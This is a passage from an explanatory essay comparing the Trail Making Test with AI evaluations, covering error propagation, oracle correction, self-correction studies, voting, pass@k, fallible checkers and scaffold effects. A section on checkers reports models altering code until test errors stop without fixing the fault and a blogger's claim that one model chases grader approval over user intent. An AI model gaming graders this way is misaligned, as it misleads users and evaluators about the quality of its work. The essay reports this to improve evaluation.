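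Thinking does not protect models in every situation. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave models a problem along with their own earlier wrong answers, without warning them that the answers were wrong. Three leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limited amount of thinking, performed 38 percent worse in mathematics and 40 percent worse in coding. The models in these tests were answering the same question again and could repeat an old answer, whereas every turn of the running-total task brought a new word.

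Errors can also spread without making the next step harder. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small Qwen3 model, with thinking turned off, process a long series of records and number each one. In ordinary runs, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, correctly adding one at each step, so every later number was wrong too.

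In another 20 runs, the software reminded the model of the true count before each new record, and the model returned to the right number within two steps every time. The reminder came from an oracle, a corrector that knows the right answer. Because the software repeated the reminder at every step, the experiment does not show whether one correction would have been enough.

These findings complicate the formula for completion time. A corrector that repairs an error and removes it from the history may also prevent further errors, which raises p for later steps. The model's accuracy in a corrected run can therefore be higher than it would be if its errors stayed in place. Using that accuracy as p in p^n would overestimate how well the model does without correction.

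### Leaving or erasing the traces

On the paper version of the Trail Making Test, crossed-out lines stay on the sheet. Woods and colleagues call the effect of this clutter "counter-adaptive", since it makes the test harder for people who are already doing badly. An early mistake can add more time than the correction itself takes, because the person has to search a more cluttered page for the rest of the trail.

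The computer version erases wrong lines, so everyone sees the same display at each point in the test. People who made more errors were still slower between errors, as described in the previous section. Clutter from wrong lines therefore cannot explain this difference on the computer version, though it may add to the difference on paper.

Erasing an error from an AI agent's history does not undo the error, because the results of the agent's actions remain in files, databases and other systems. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed the history and the results separately to see how each affected the rest of the task.

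In one experiment, an agent was filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and had entered a wrong value. The researchers froze the task at that point and had another model continue from several versions of the history, leaving the wrong value in the grid each time. When they added a note that identified the error and gave the right value, the new model got 66 percent of the next entries right, compared with 51 percent after a note of the same length with no useful information. When they rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the right value, the score was 44 percent, compared with 50 percent for the original history.

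Both edits gave the model the correct answer, but the rewritten history also implied that there was nothing left to repair. The edits also differed in their apparent source, since the note came from the user and the rewritten entry seemed to be the agent's own work. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of a false record.

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They either kept the change or removed it and, independently of that, told the next model either that the change had succeeded or that it had failed. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed.

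| | Record reports failure | Record reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 45% | 28% |
| Change present in the database | 38% | 49% |

The models did better when the record matched the database. In the Trail Making Test, the equivalent of the worst case would be erasing a wrong line but leaving the person at the wrong circle. This doesn't happen in either version of the test, because the person always goes back to the last correct circle.

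Agents can produce this kind of mismatch without any interference. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their grid tasks, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of them the grid held a wrong value that the agent's record listed as successfully entered. A scaffold that tidied up such a history without checking the grid would remove evidence that the next model needs.

### A million steps without an error

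Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took correction much further with a system called MAKER. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a thinking mode.

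MAKER's scaffold prompts the model for one move at a time. Each request contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position. The rest of the history is left out, so earlier wrong answers are never in the model's input. The scaffold collects answers to the same request until one is k votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these are more often wrong. It then puts the winning move and position into the next request.

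If the model chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer, the probability that the right one wins the vote is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The formula is easier to understand as odds. A model with 99 percent accuracy has odds of 99 to 1 of being right on a single vote. Requiring a lead of k votes raises the odds to 99^k to 1, which is about 970,000 to 1 for a lead of three and 96 million to 1 for a lead of four. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is the probability of getting one move right raised to the power of 1,048,575, the number of moves.

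| Lead required (k) | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | effectively 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 107 | effectively 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more votes and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Correction here mostly adds computing rather than time, since the scaffold can collect the votes for a move simultaneously. In the actual run, the model gave the wrong answer only about once in a thousand attempts, so a lead of three was enough.

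This result depends on correcting each move before starting the next. If a model with 99 percent accuracy made 1,000 moves between votes, it would rarely produce the same correct sequence twice, and Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that solving the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes MAKER's success to combining very small steps with a vote on each one.

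Voting also depends on the model making different mistakes on different attempts. If the wrong answer to a step is more common than the right one, more votes make failure more likely. If the model is right 40 percent of the time on such a step, the right answer would win the vote 23 percent of the time with a required lead of three, and 16 percent of the time with a required lead of four. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that copies of a model can share errors because they have the same training and similar prompts, so a majority may agree on a wrong answer.

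MAKER came close to this problem at step 10,241, where the right answer eventually won after 18 votes. In the wrong answers Meyerson and colleagues published for this step, the model read one stack of disks from the wrong end and so chose the wrong disk to move. By contrast, voting brought only a small improvement on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where the model answered without writing out any reasoning and its earlier answers stayed in the conversation.

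MAKER's perfect score shows that GPT-4.1 mini can very reliably follow a written procedure for one move, and that its errors on this puzzle mostly differ from one attempt to the next. It does not show that the model could make a million moves in a row. At 99.9 percent accuracy per move and without voting, the model would have an even chance of making 693 moves without an error, and only a 36 percent chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle. The model also did not have to find a strategy, because the researchers put one in every prompt.

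A model that made ten times as many errors could get the same perfect score with a required lead of four. The two results would look the same unless the evaluators also reported the number of votes, about 3.2 million for the more accurate model and 4.3 million for the other.

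## Finding an error and repairing it

A person who skips circle L on Part B of the Trail Making Test can still notice that something is wrong, locate the wrong connection, and repair it by finding the right circle. *Detection*, as defined earlier, covers both noticing and locating, but a person can do one without the other. Someone who reaches circle 13 and sees L still unconnected knows they made a mistake, but may have to search for where it happened.

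*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly divides error handling into three separate tasks for language models: judging whether a solution is wrong, finding the first wrong step, and producing a corrected solution.

In the Trail Making Test, the examiner notices and locates errors for the person taking it. Suppose two people both draw a line from 12 to 13, skipping L. One is about to turn back when the examiner points out the error, and the other thinks the test is over. Both return to 12, find L and finish in 86 seconds. Under the Army's original rule, the first person would have corrected the trail and the second would have handed it in with a circle missing. Under Reitan's rule, they get the same score. The difference between them may matter clinically, because Armitage found that brain damage makes people worse at recognising their own errors.

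### Errors that people find themselves

Examiners can record who found each error, but they rarely do. In *The effects of multi-domain versus single-domain cognitive training*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2012) tested mental training in Shanghai on healthy people aged 65 to 75. They used a version of the Trail Making Test in which Part B alternates between numbers and colours. They recorded the time, the number of errors, the number of reminders participants received, and the number of errors participants found and corrected themselves before finishing.

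The table gives the averages for the 193 people who took the test before the training began.

| Average per person | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Reminders | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Errors the participant found | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Participants found about one in six of their Part B errors themselves. They might have found more with more time, since an examiner who speaks immediately leaves little time to notice an error. But the examiners in this trial don't seem to have spoken every time. On Part A they recorded about one reminder for every thirteen errors, though they may have counted only some of their corrections as reminders. Most Part A errors were therefore counted neither as self-corrected nor as followed by a reminder, and the averages don't show what happened to them.

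Six months after the training, people who had attended at least 19 of the 24 sessions needed an average of 0.12 reminders on Part B, compared with 0.80 for people who had attended fewer, but their completion times of 181 and 207 seconds did not differ significantly. Immediately after the training, the two groups had differed significantly in completion time but not in reminders. The participants had decided for themselves how many sessions to attend. Cheng and colleagues also compared the groups on many measures, so chance could account for some of these differences.

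Counts of self-found errors are especially unstable because these errors are rare. Before any training, the randomly chosen control group had significantly more of them on Part A than the other two groups.

### Telling a model where its mistake is

Researchers can separate these abilities more easily in a language model, because they can stop it at any step, supply one piece of information and let it continue. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, all written by Google's PaLM 2. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. For four of the five types of puzzle, people with no special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they almost always agreed. A program marked most of the solutions to the fifth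 type.

The researchers then asked five models to name the step with the first mistake or to report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9 percent correct. When it reasoned about each step separately, it was right 91 percent of the time on puzzles about shuffled objects but 10 percent of the time on logical deduction. Checking step by step also made the models report mistakes in more of the solutions that had none.

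To test repair separately, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of its first mistake. The scaffold removed that step and everything after it, and the model rewrote the step, up to eight times if it kept producing the same one. The model then continued from there to an answer. For comparison, the scaffold also sent the model back to a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers put right, true location | Wrong answers put right, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
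|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% |

Of the experiments described here, this one is the closest to an examiner pointing at the wrong circle. PaLM 2 was told where it had gone wrong but got no hint about the right step, just as the examiner never draws the missing line. The model corrected between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers when given the true location of the mistake as when given a random one. It could therefore repair many errors that it had not avoided, provided that something else found them. The right answers that it changed to wrong ones came from solutions with a mistake that had not affected the result.

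Even with the true location of the error, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle, whereas nearly everyone finishes the Trail Making Test. One likely reason is that the scaffold sent the model back only once. If PaLM 2 made another mistake after the restart, the scaffold didn't catch it, while an examiner keeps watching for errors until the last circle.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, find it unsurprising that models can repair errors in this way. Once the scaffold has removed the mistake, the model only has to write the next step, as it was doing before. Likewise, a person who goes back to circle 12 only has to look for L again. This kind of repair gives the test-taker a second chance to avoid the error, so a corrected score reflects how often they get a step right within a few tries, but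 not whether they would have known to try again.

### Telling a model that its answer is wrong

A corrector can raise a score considerably without pointing to a particular step. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. The model answered each problem, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

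| GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% |
| Revision stops when the answer is right | 84.3% |
| One round of revision, no outside help | 75.1% |
| Two rounds of revision, no outside help | 74.7% |

The researchers got the 84.3 percent by comparing every answer with the true one and ending the revision as soon as the two matched. GPT-3.5 therefore never revised a right answer, so revision could raise its score but not lower it. Without the answer key, the model had to decide whether to keep each answer. It kept most of them, but its changes were more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

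The 84.3 percent therefore partly reflects the oracle's knowledge of which answers were wrong. The extreme case is someone who knows nothing about the subject and guesses at random, which gives the right answer to a four-option question 25 percent of the time. If an oracle rejects each wrong guess and allows up to two more among the remaining options, that rises to 75 percent.

Huang and colleagues also found a large effect on real multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 initially answered 75.8 percent correctly. Its accuracy rose to 89.7 percent with the oracle, but fell to 38.1 percent after one round of revision without it. The stronger GPT-4 also dropped from 95.5 percent to 89.0 percent after two rounds of revising its mathematics answers unaided.

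Both models are long out of date, but Samanta and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in newer ones. They tested eight open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, on questions in mathematics, science and common sense. The models wrote their reasoning as separate steps. When an oracle indicated only that the answer was wrong, each model had to find the first wrong step itself, and the scaffold restarted it from there. This produced gains of 15 to 31 percent.

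Depending on the model, between 36 and 90 percent of these restarts began before the first mistake, and the larger models were generally better at finding it. Restarts that began before the mistake led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as those that left it in place, which fits the evidence that errors in a model's history can cause further errors. The researchers had no perfect record of where the first mistakes were, so they relied on the judgement of three Claude models, which all agreed in 68 percent of cases.

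Without the oracle, the models were weakest at noticing their errors. They flagged 76 percent of their wrong answers, but also 25 percent of their right ones. In the end, they corrected 10.8 percent of the answers that were wrong at first and changed 3.9 percent of the right ones to wrong answers.

At those rates, checking would improve a model's accuracy only if it started below about 73 percent. A model that starts with half its answers right would rise to about 53 percent. One that starts with 90 percent right would fall to about 88 percent, because it has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. The real threshold will vary, since a more accurate model may also be better at leaving right answers alone, but the calculation helps explain how GPT-4 could lose accuracy by checking its work.

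### A model's own errors and other people's

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it has the knowledge and doesn't apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one simple example, the question is 1 + 1, and the wrong answer, 3, is already in either the model's own answer or the user's message. A model that corrects the user but not itself has the knowledge and isn't applying it to its own answer.

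Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first. The table shows how often they reached the right answer despite the error.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 88% | 18% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% |

Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

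blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on own errors / accuracy on the user's errors)

A model that corrected 90 percent of the user's errors and 30 percent of its own would have a blind spot of 67 percent. The average for the 14 models was 64.5 percent, which roughly means that they failed to correct almost two thirds of the errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, also had a blind spot, of 41 percent.

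These errors were planted, and the models had the knowledge to correct most of them. When Tsui took real mistakes by three small models and showed them to the same models as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The 64.5 percent figure is good evidence that the blind spot exists, but it greatly overstates the share of everyday errors a model could fix if it saw them as someone else's.

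When the software added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the models' blind spot shrank by 89 percent on average. In the Trail Making Test, this would be like an examiner saying "wait" without pointing at anything. Every answer in the benchmark contained an error, so the word was still outside help, and the result does not show how often it would make a model abandon a right answer.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, studied the label's effect more closely. They planted a false statement in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the statement word for word as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points.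 For example, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected a false calculation that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it rejected 87 percent of those repeated as a memory entry.

Qwen2.5 72B identified the planted error in 3 percent of cases after a general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors, 17 percent after an ordinary request to check its reasoning, and 70 percent with the memory label. Repeating the statement inside the model's own reasoning also barely helped, so the label mattered as well as the reminder of where to look.

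Many of the models that failed to name the error still reached the right answer without mentioning it, and the new labels made little difference to their final answers. Because a model can repair an error without showing that it noticed, an evaluator who counted only announced corrections would undercount them. Chen and colleagues used 30 problems for each combination and chose ones where the model had left the error uncorrected, so their percentages do not show how common the failure is in general.

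### How far reasoning models have closed the gap

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, had little or no blind spot on Tsui's benchmark. Some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without reasoning. When the error was in its own answer, it recovered 12 percent of the time without reasoning and 84 percent of the time with it. When "Wait" was added to the version without reasoning, it recovered 87 percent of the time.

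Training probably explains much of the difference. Ordinary training examples rarely contain words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". Typical examples in two large collections written by reasoning models contain 30 to 170 of them. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent.

The results from 2026 are a little more mixed. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 named the planted error every time, wherever it appeared, although each version had only 10 to 13 trials. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B named 77 percent of the errors in its own reasoning, and no other label led to a significantly higher rate. But Qwen3-30B, also with reasoning turned on, named 53 percent of the errors in its own reasoning and 83 percent of those in the memory entry.

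Reasoning models also correct errors that give no outward sign. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow an obvious problem, such as a contradiction, from those made when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Reasoning models consistently made the second kind, which was largely absent in ordinary models. The study counted only cases where a model abandoned a wrong line of reasoning and reached the right answer, so it cannot show how many errors the models missed.

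So on short problems with planted errors, reasoning models now correct their own work almost as well as they correct the work of others. They can still miss many errors in both. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five errors planted in each. The model found 22 to 28 percent of the errors, whether it reviewed the work in the original session or in a new one with no record of having written it. Reviewing in a new session worked better than reviewing twice in the original session, but not significantly better than reviewing once there.

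These percentages are only a rough guide. Some of the planted errors were omissions or advice that didn't suit the situation, which are hard for any reviewer to spot. The model found 40 to 50 percent of the factual errors. The records are also weak. Song kept no raw output from the model and later excluded one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file.

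Samanta and colleagues also conclude that the main obstacle is still models' difficulty in judging their own answers, though the GPT-OSS models judged theirs more reliably than the older models did. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may be considerably better at noticing their errors.

### What each evaluation leaves to the model

A score is evidence only of the abilities that the evaluation leaves to the test-taker. The table shows who supplies each ability under different rules. Some cases don't fit a single row, because a test suite's error message often describes a symptom that appears far from the faulty line, and the model must still do some of the searching.

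| Evaluation | Avoiding | Noticing | Locating | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail Making Test, Army rule | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Trail Making Test, Reitan's rule | Person | Examiner | Examiner | Person |
| Model works with no outside feedback | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Test suite reports only "failed" | Model | Test suite | Model | Model |
| Test suite reports an error message | Model | Test suite | Shared | Model |
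| Answer key decides when revision stops | Model | Oracle | Model | Model |
| Oracle gives the first wrong step | Model | Oracle | Oracle | Model |
| Human helper points out the faulty line | Model | Helper | Helper | Model |
| Human helper rewrites the faulty line | Model | Helper | Helper | Helper |

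## Retries, automatic checks and scaffolds

A person taking the Trail Making Test gets one attempt at each sheet, but evaluators can run an AI model on the same task ten times. A model that succeeds in three of those runs can score 30 percent, 71 percent or less than 1 percent, depending on how the evaluators combine the results.

### One success or every success

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

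pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Evaluators don't know p, so they run the model n times, count the c successes, and work out what would happen if they drew k of those runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the estimate for a single attempt is 30 percent. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. In 35 of them, all three runs are failures. The other 85 include at least one success, so pass@3 is 85/120, or 71 percent. Only one choice contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8 percent.

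Putting p = 0.3 into the first pair of formulas gives somewhat different answers, 66 percent and 2.7 percent. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k, while the drawing method's estimates average out to the correct values over many sets of ten runs. With either method, ten runs of one task give only a rough estimate, and evaluators normally average over many tasks.

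Two very different models can have the same average success rate. One might have a 30 percent chance of solving each task, while the other always solves the same 30 percent of tasks and never solves the rest.

| | One attempt | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every task | 30% | 66% | 3% |
| Always solves 30% of the tasks | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Retries greatly help a model that is unreliable on every task, but they don't help one that always solves two thirds of the tasks and always fails the rest. Both models can have a pass@3 of about 66 percent, so someone who sees only that score can't tell which kind of model produced it.

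Companies still report scores of this kind. The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2 percent "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does from its compiled form. If the four attempts at each task were independent, the success rate for a single attempt could be from 70 to 99 percent, and the chance of succeeding on all four could be from 24 to 99 percent.

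### Who picks the successful attempt

A user who runs a model three times needs to know which answer is right. Picking one at random gives the same chance of a right answer as a single attempt, however high pass@3 is. In the example with ten runs, a user who could always pick out a right answer whenever there is one would raise the success rate from 30 to 71 percent.

Evaluators often choose among a model's attempts using hidden tests, which the model never sees. They grade every attempt and count the task as solved if any passes. Hidden tests used this way are an oracle, because someone with a new problem doesn't have them. The resulting score, pass@k, is the highest that any method of choosing among those attempts could achieve. Hidden tests that grade only one final answer don't help the model.

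Visible tests are more realistic, since programmers often have a test suite before they ask a model for a change. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses checks similarly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids that illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In this system, several agents separately write programs to apply the rule and test them on the example pairs. A program can reproduce all the examples and still contain the wrong rule, so passing the test does not guarantee a right answer.

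The same system also has a second stage, a refiner that inspects the agents' solutions and revises their answers, so the system can repair an answer as well as choose one. It scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, so the score can't be attributed to the refiner or the underlying model alone.

A model can also choose among its own attempts by reviewing them or by taking a vote, as MAKER did at every move of the Towers of Hanoi. This needs no outside knowledge, but the quality of the choice is limited by how well the model judges its own work.

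### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Suppose a model keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer. Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

When the open models that Samanta and colleagues tested checked their own work, they accepted 24 percent of wrong answers (f) and 75 percent of right ones (a). At those rates, a model that is right 30 percent of the time and retries until it accepts its own answer would end up right 57 percent of the time. With a perfect checker, it would end up right 100 percent of the time.

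Even a good checker is much less trustworthy on hard tasks. If it accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, 81 percent of the answers it accepts are right when the model's accuracy is 30 percent, but only 17 percent are right when the model's accuracy is 2 percent, because wrong answers then far outnumber right ones.

Retries make this worse on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks. In the table's hypothetical benchmark, the model has 90 percent accuracy on 50 easy tasks and 2 percent on 50 hard ones. It stops as soon as the checker accepts an answer.

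| Attempts allowed | Tasks the checker accepts | Actually right | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 46 | 5 |
| 3 | 66 | 52 | 14 |
| 10 | 86 | 56 | 30 |

Allowing ten attempts instead of one adds 35 accepted tasks but only about ten right answers. The model finishes the easy tasks early, so most later attempts are on hard tasks, where most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. An evaluation that used the checker's verdicts as the score would report a success rate of 86 percent for a model whose answers were right 56 percent of the time.

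The calculation assumes that each wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. A test suite with a gap breaks this assumption because it accepts the same wrong program every time. A model that sees the error messages can also change its program until the messages stop, without fixing the fault. Some models may look for such gaps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", even where that differs from what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement. A model like that would raise f well above the rate the checker's designers measured on ordinary mistakes.

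Evaluators can avoid most of the inflation by grading the final answer with tests that were not used to choose it. In the example above, they would report 56 percent after ten attempts. A checker can also reject right answers, which uses up attempts and makes the model seem worse than it is.

### Someone who guesses every circle

With enough corrections, a person can finish the Trail Making Test without any of the abilities it measures. Suppose someone taking Part A starts at circle 1 and picks unconnected circles at random, while the examiner rejects each wrong choice. At first there are 24 unconnected circles and only one of them is right, so the guesser makes 23 errors on average before finding circle 2. The next connection takes 22 errors on average, then 21, and so on down to the last circle, which is the only one left. The expected total is

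23 + 22 + 21 + … + 1 + 0 = 276 errors

The guesser always finishes if an examiner corrects each error and there is no time limit, but would have only about one chance in 6 × 10^23 of drawing the trail correctly without the examiner. Finishing therefore does not show whether a person can follow a sequence of numbers.

The guesser can be detected from the completion time. Each error on the computer version of Part A added 3.56 seconds, so 276 errors would add about 16 minutes, while healthy adults completed all of Part A in 37 seconds on average. On Part B, where each error added 4.25 seconds, the same number would add nearly 20 minutes. A guesser who never picked the same wrong circle twice for one connection would make half as many errors, but these would still add about eight minutes on Part A.

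The usual five-minute limit would stop both guessers in most cases. It leaves time for at most 84 errors at 3.56 seconds each, and the first guesser has less than a 1 in 4,000 chance of finishing with so few. But the limit catches only extreme cases, so the person in the earlier example who got only half the steps right would just seem slow.

An AI evaluation that checked each step, allowed unlimited retries and reported only the success rate would give the guesser 100 percent. Even a time limit might not help, because a computer could make all 276 errors in a fraction of a second. The Trail Making Test protects against guessing because every error worsens the score, and an evaluation loses that protection if retries don't affect the score.

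### The same models in three scaffolds

Besides allowing retries, a scaffold determines how a model plans, which tools it has and whether anything reviews its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much these choices matter by running five models in three scaffolds on the same questions. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The study used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2.

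In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner divides the task into parts, an actor carries them out, and a rater reviews progress and can ask for a revision. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt, with no rater.

The models attempted each question three times, and Starace averaged all the attempts, so the scores estimate single-attempt accuracy rather than pass@3. The software reran attempts that had crashed, but never those that ended in a wrong answer.

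The table shows the difference in Level 2 accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffolds. An error involving Anthropic's web-fetching tool crashed many of the Claude runs, so Starace calculated the differences both with those runs counted as wrong and without them.

| Model | Gap, faulty runs counted as wrong | Gap, faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
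| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

Opus's accuracy varied the most between scaffolds, from 56 percent in ReAct to 84 percent in Planner-Actor-Rater. Gemini's ranged from about 69 to 86 percent. Comparing Opus in its best scaffold with Gemini in its worst would put Opus 15 points ahead, and the opposite comparison would put Gemini 30 points ahead, but neither difference would be much evidence about the models themselves.

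Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. This held within the Claude family on Level 1 once the faulty runs were excluded, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where Opus was affected at least as much as the smaller models. GPT-5.5's scores changed little on either level. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a scaffold's effect on one model and subtract the same number of points from another model's score.

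The 28-point estimate is uncertain because about a fifth of Opus's Level 2 runs in the two structured scaffolds failed to finish, almost all because of the fault. If those runs would have succeeded as often as the others, 28 points is the right estimate. But the fault arose when a model fetched web pages, and the questions that needed the most pages may have been harder than average. In that case, excluding the unfinished runs made the structured scaffolds seem better than they were, and the true gap is between 14 and 28 points.

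The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct reflects the tools as well as how the scaffold organises the work. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and Gemini scored 75 percent with the one that included a rater and 86 percent with the one that didn't. How a scaffold organises the work can evidently change a score by itself, and adding a rater does not always raise it.

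The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting errors. When a tool call failed during a Level 2 run, the run still ended in a right answer 38 percent of the time with ReAct, 57 percent with Planner-Actor-Rater and 51 percent with planner-then-executor. The rater may have caught some of the errors, but planner-then-executor, which has no rater, did nearly as well. ReAct also made about 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with nine and six for the other two, so its runs had more chances to go wrong several times.

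Starace turned off the models' reasoning modes, and a model that reasons at length might depend less on a planner. But other research suggests that the general effect is real. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the problems on a software-repair benchmark with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62 percent with more. Another study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks found that changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of systems fairly stable.

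Starace also divided the total cost of the runs by the number of right answers, so failed attempts raise the result much as errors raise the completion time on the Trail Making Test. On Level 2, the cost per right answer ranged from $0.23 for Gemini with planner-then-executor to $1.20 for Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater.

### What the adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3 changed

Scaffold effects can be just as large with the leading models of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The model sees the current state, chooses an action, sees the result, and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists in its *Results* a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, dated 17 November 2026, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model scored 70.3 percent on the standard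 setup.

The two setups differ in what information they carry forward. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup keeps the notes that the model selects. The adapted setup, called a *provider adapter*, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

In July, OpenAI examined the games an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played on the official setup (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages.

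OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized material that the original setup had deleted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced about a sixth as much text. The original setup was like giving the Trail Making Test to someone who forgot the rule after every circle and had to work it out again from the line drawn so far.

These changes supply memory, but they do not check the model's moves, point out its mistakes or give it new tools. ARC Prize's software retries a structured reply that it cannot read, but this corrects only the reply's format, not a bad move. Better memory probably helps the model correct itself, because it can recognise that an idea failed if it has a record of why it tried it. But the model still has to detect the failure and find a better move.

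Scores from the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how much the missing memory lowered performance. The table gives these scores at four levels of reasoning effort, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
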